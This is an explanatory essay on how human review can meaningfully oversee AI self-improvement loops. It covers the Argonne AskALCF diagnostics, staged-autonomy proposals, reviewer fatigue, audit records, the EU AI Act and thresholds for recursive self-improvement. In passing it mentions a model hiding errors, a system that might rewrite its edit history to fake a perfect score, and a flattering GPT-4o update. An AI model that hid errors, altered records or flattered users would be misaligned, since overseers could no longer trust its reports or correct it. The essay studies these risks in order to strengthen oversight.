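*AskALCF* (Jiang, Keceli and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that answers questions from users of the supercomputers at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. A diagnostic program examines the assistant's answers and assigns each failure to a cause, such as missing documentation or a bad search. People improve the diagnostic program by changing its rules and instructions, without retraining a model.

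A reviewer who notices a recurring error proposes one limited change. Before anyone tests it, the reviewer lists the target cases that should improve and the control cases that should stay the same. The team accepts the change only if both predictions hold. It also measures how often the program agrees with experts on 150 answers, and hides 52 of them from whoever designs the changes.

The researchers tested 12 changes and accepted three. Agreement with the experts rose from 108 to 123 of the 150 answers, and from 35 to 40 of the 52 that had been set aside. Chance may explain part of this gain. When the researchers edited the instructions without changing their meaning, 9 of 171 diagnoses changed in one run and 11 in another.

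Most of the rejected changes were attempts to alter an AI judge's conclusion without giving it new evidence. The judge helped most when the rules had relied on missing or weak evidence, because it could search the documentation itself. Its stated confidence did not reliably indicate when it should overrule the rules. Jiang and colleagues therefore let it overrule only seven kinds of decision, all based on evidence it could check independently.

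An experiment on the assistant shows why an update needs more than one measure of success. The assistant often asked users for details it didn't need, so the researchers changed its instructions. They compared the new version with a fresh run of the old one on 288 questions, using two language models.

| Model | Version | Asked a clarifying question | Failed to ask for a missing detail |
|---|---|---|---|
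| Claude Opus 4.8 | Old, fresh run | 128 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | New | 101 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 | Old, fresh run | 68 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 | New | 37 | 24 |

The new instructions reduced the number of questions but led to more wrong guesses, which counting only questions would have missed. Someone still has to decide whether fewer interruptions are worth more wrong guesses. Rerunning the old version also mattered. It had asked 145 questions with Claude in its original run, so a comparison with that run would have shown a drop of 44 instead of 27. The control cases also changed, so the team couldn't tell whether the improvement came from the intended instruction or merely from a different prompt.

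Experts must approve every change before it reaches users. The software can draft and propose a new documentation page, but its account doesn't have permission to publish it. But the approval process has had little practical testing. At the time of the paper, no proposed documentation change had passed review and entered the live system, and all the measured improvements came from offline experiments.

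*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) proposes reducing human review gradually, one skill at a time. The agent first only observes a professional. It then writes drafts that the professional reviews in full, later produces work that needs approval before it has any outside effect, and finally acts alone under monitoring. To gain autonomy in a skill, the agent needs a low and falling rate of human corrections, and a person has to authorize the step. If quality falls, the software withdraws the autonomy without human approval. This asymmetry makes sense when an unnecessary restriction only wastes time but an undeserved promotion could do damage.

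A falling correction rate can also mean that the reviewer has stopped paying attention. Suppose the agent makes mistakes in 5% of its work and the limit for promotion is 2%. A careful reviewer corrects all of them, so the agent isn't promoted. A tired reviewer who notices only one mistake in five corrects 1% of the work, and the agent qualifies without having improved. Weber and Taneja recommend occasionally planting known errors. If the tired reviewer found only 4 of 20 planted errors, the developers could estimate that the real error rate was five times the correction rate.

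Weber and Taneja claim that every update traces back to a human correction or decision, and say this distinguishes their loop from open-ended self-improvement. Their design weakens this claim because an AI judge can supply most of the training weight. When the system generates several answers, the judge ranks them, and each rejected answer becomes a training comparison. In their trial, each of these comparisons has a weight of 0.35, while a human correction has a weight of 1. With eight answers, the seven automatic comparisons total 2.45, so the judge supplies 71% of the weight even when a person makes a correction. To see how much of an update comes from people, developers would have to record the total weight from each source as well as where each training example came from.

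Two employees of the company Pheo ran the trial, using 40 to 60 prompts per condition. An AI judge scored the answers before any person had reviewed them. The trial therefore provides no evidence on whether the promotion rules work.

### What makes a verdict binding

A reviewer's rejection is binding only if the update can't go ahead without approval, so silence can't count as approval. If it did, developers could get any update through by proposing more than the reviewers had time to read. In the Argonne system, a diagnosis that no expert has reviewed stays "uncertain" and never counts as agreement.

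Reviewers also need the power to reverse an update, because some faults appear only in use. Keeping a copy of the old version isn't always enough. Suppose model B replaces model A, writes training data for model C, and is then found to hide errors. Restoring A leaves C in place, and C may hide errors too. Developers therefore need a record of which systems and datasets B helped to produce, so that they can withdraw or retest those as well. Developers can't undo some actions, such as releasing a model's weights to the public, so these need approval beforehand.

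The time allowed for review should depend on the evidence reviewers need. If a test takes three weeks, a one-week deadline forces them to judge without its results. Developers can set a deadline for routine updates, but if the review isn't finished by then, the old version should keep running.

Reviewers also need records that the system can't change. The Darwin Gödel Machine's perfect score might have looked like a success if the machine could have rewritten its edit history. The software at Argonne saves human decisions in a store where entries can be added but not changed. A useful record also includes what the reviewer saw, because approving a misleading summary is a different mistake from ignoring a clear warning.

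Finally, reviewers shouldn't answer to people who gain from approval. A reviewer whose manager has promised a release date has a reason to describe a serious fault as minor. Reviewers should also be able to block a release or appeal to someone who can. Without that power, more time wouldn't have helped the experts who had concerns about OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update.

Outside reviewers have less to gain from a release, but they usually know less about the system and depend on the developer for access. Huxiu's *递归自我改进(RSI)成为AI界新焦点，风险与监管方案引发讨论* (2026), a Chinese commentary on recursive self-improvement, proposes giving outside bodies substantial access to models. It also proposes dividing evaluation so that no single system can complete the loop alone, requiring human approval for all major changes, and making named people responsible. Even then, a developer that could choose and dismiss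 its outside reviewers would have influence over their verdicts.

### How existing rules measure up

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, watch for their own tendency to trust it too much, override or reverse its output, and stop it. This gives them power over individual outputs, but the article doesn't require them to be independent of whoever benefits from the system. The Act also largely exempts research and development before a system reaches the market, which is when much of a self-improvement loop happens.

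In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that people can't perform the oversight they require. The policies may then do harm, because the presence of a reviewer makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable and lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility. Green proposed that agencies first show evidence that the planned oversight works, then submit their case to public review.

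Green's argument counts against nominal human correction, but it doesn't show that all human correction must fail. Developers could apply the same standard to a self-improvement loop by testing reviewers before relying on their approval. They could give reviewers 50 updates, ten of them with serious planted faults, under normal time pressure. If the reviewers approved six of the ten faulty updates, the developers would know that human approval provided little protection.

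Rules for self-improvement are less settled. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) reports that in 2024 an international group of scientists called for a "red line" against any AI system improving itself without explicit human approval and assistance. But the criteria for meaningful approval were still unclear. A person who clicks "approve" on a summary written by the system would satisfy the wording of the rule without necessarily correcting anything.

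Thresholds could at least determine when stronger review must begin. The Institute for Security and Technology, a US non-profit, is working on such thresholds with developers and researchers. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson asks how to distinguish routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement and which arrangements need stronger safeguards. The institute's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* finds broad agreement that systems capable of recursive self-improvement need a new kind of oversight, but "no consensus on what that should look like."

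The Huxiu commentary offers a more specific scale with five levels:

| Level | What the AI does | What the proposal requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assists with ordinary development | Nothing extra |
| 2 | Optimises automatically towards a fixed goal | Isolation and saved logs |
| 3 | Proposes hypotheses and changes its own structure | Limits on resources and access, and outside tests |
| 4 | Does most of the research and development | A special licence and continuous audits |
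| 5 | Improves itself through the complete loop | A ban in principle on unsupervised development, with the strictest security and joint international assessment for any experiment |

A company that assesses its own level of AI automation can avoid rules tied to that level. Suppose stronger rules applied once AI systems did half of a company's research with only high-level supervision. The company could stay below half by counting a brief human check as close supervision. A threshold is more binding if an outside body can inspect the records behind the company's figure, and if crossing the threshold triggers a consequence that the company can't postpone.

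In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would, as an experiment, wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. The wait comes at the right point in the loop, before a model helps to build its successor, and it gives people time they might otherwise lose to competition.

In two weeks, or about ten working days, one reviewer could give 2,000 verdicts. If the reviewer found no failures, they could be 95% confident that the failure rate was below about 0.15%, assuming they recognised every failure and the model behaved normally during the test. Ten reviewers could lower that limit to about 0.015%. That many verdicts would be enough to find common faults, but not a fault that appears once in 100,000 tasks or only after months of research.

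If reviewers find a serious fault just before the waiting period ends, someone must also have the authority to keep the model out of research after it ends, even if the company's leaders want to proceed. A company can abandon a rule it imposed on itself. An agreement that let an outside body extend the wait would be harder to abandon, though that body would need enough access to know when an extension was justified.
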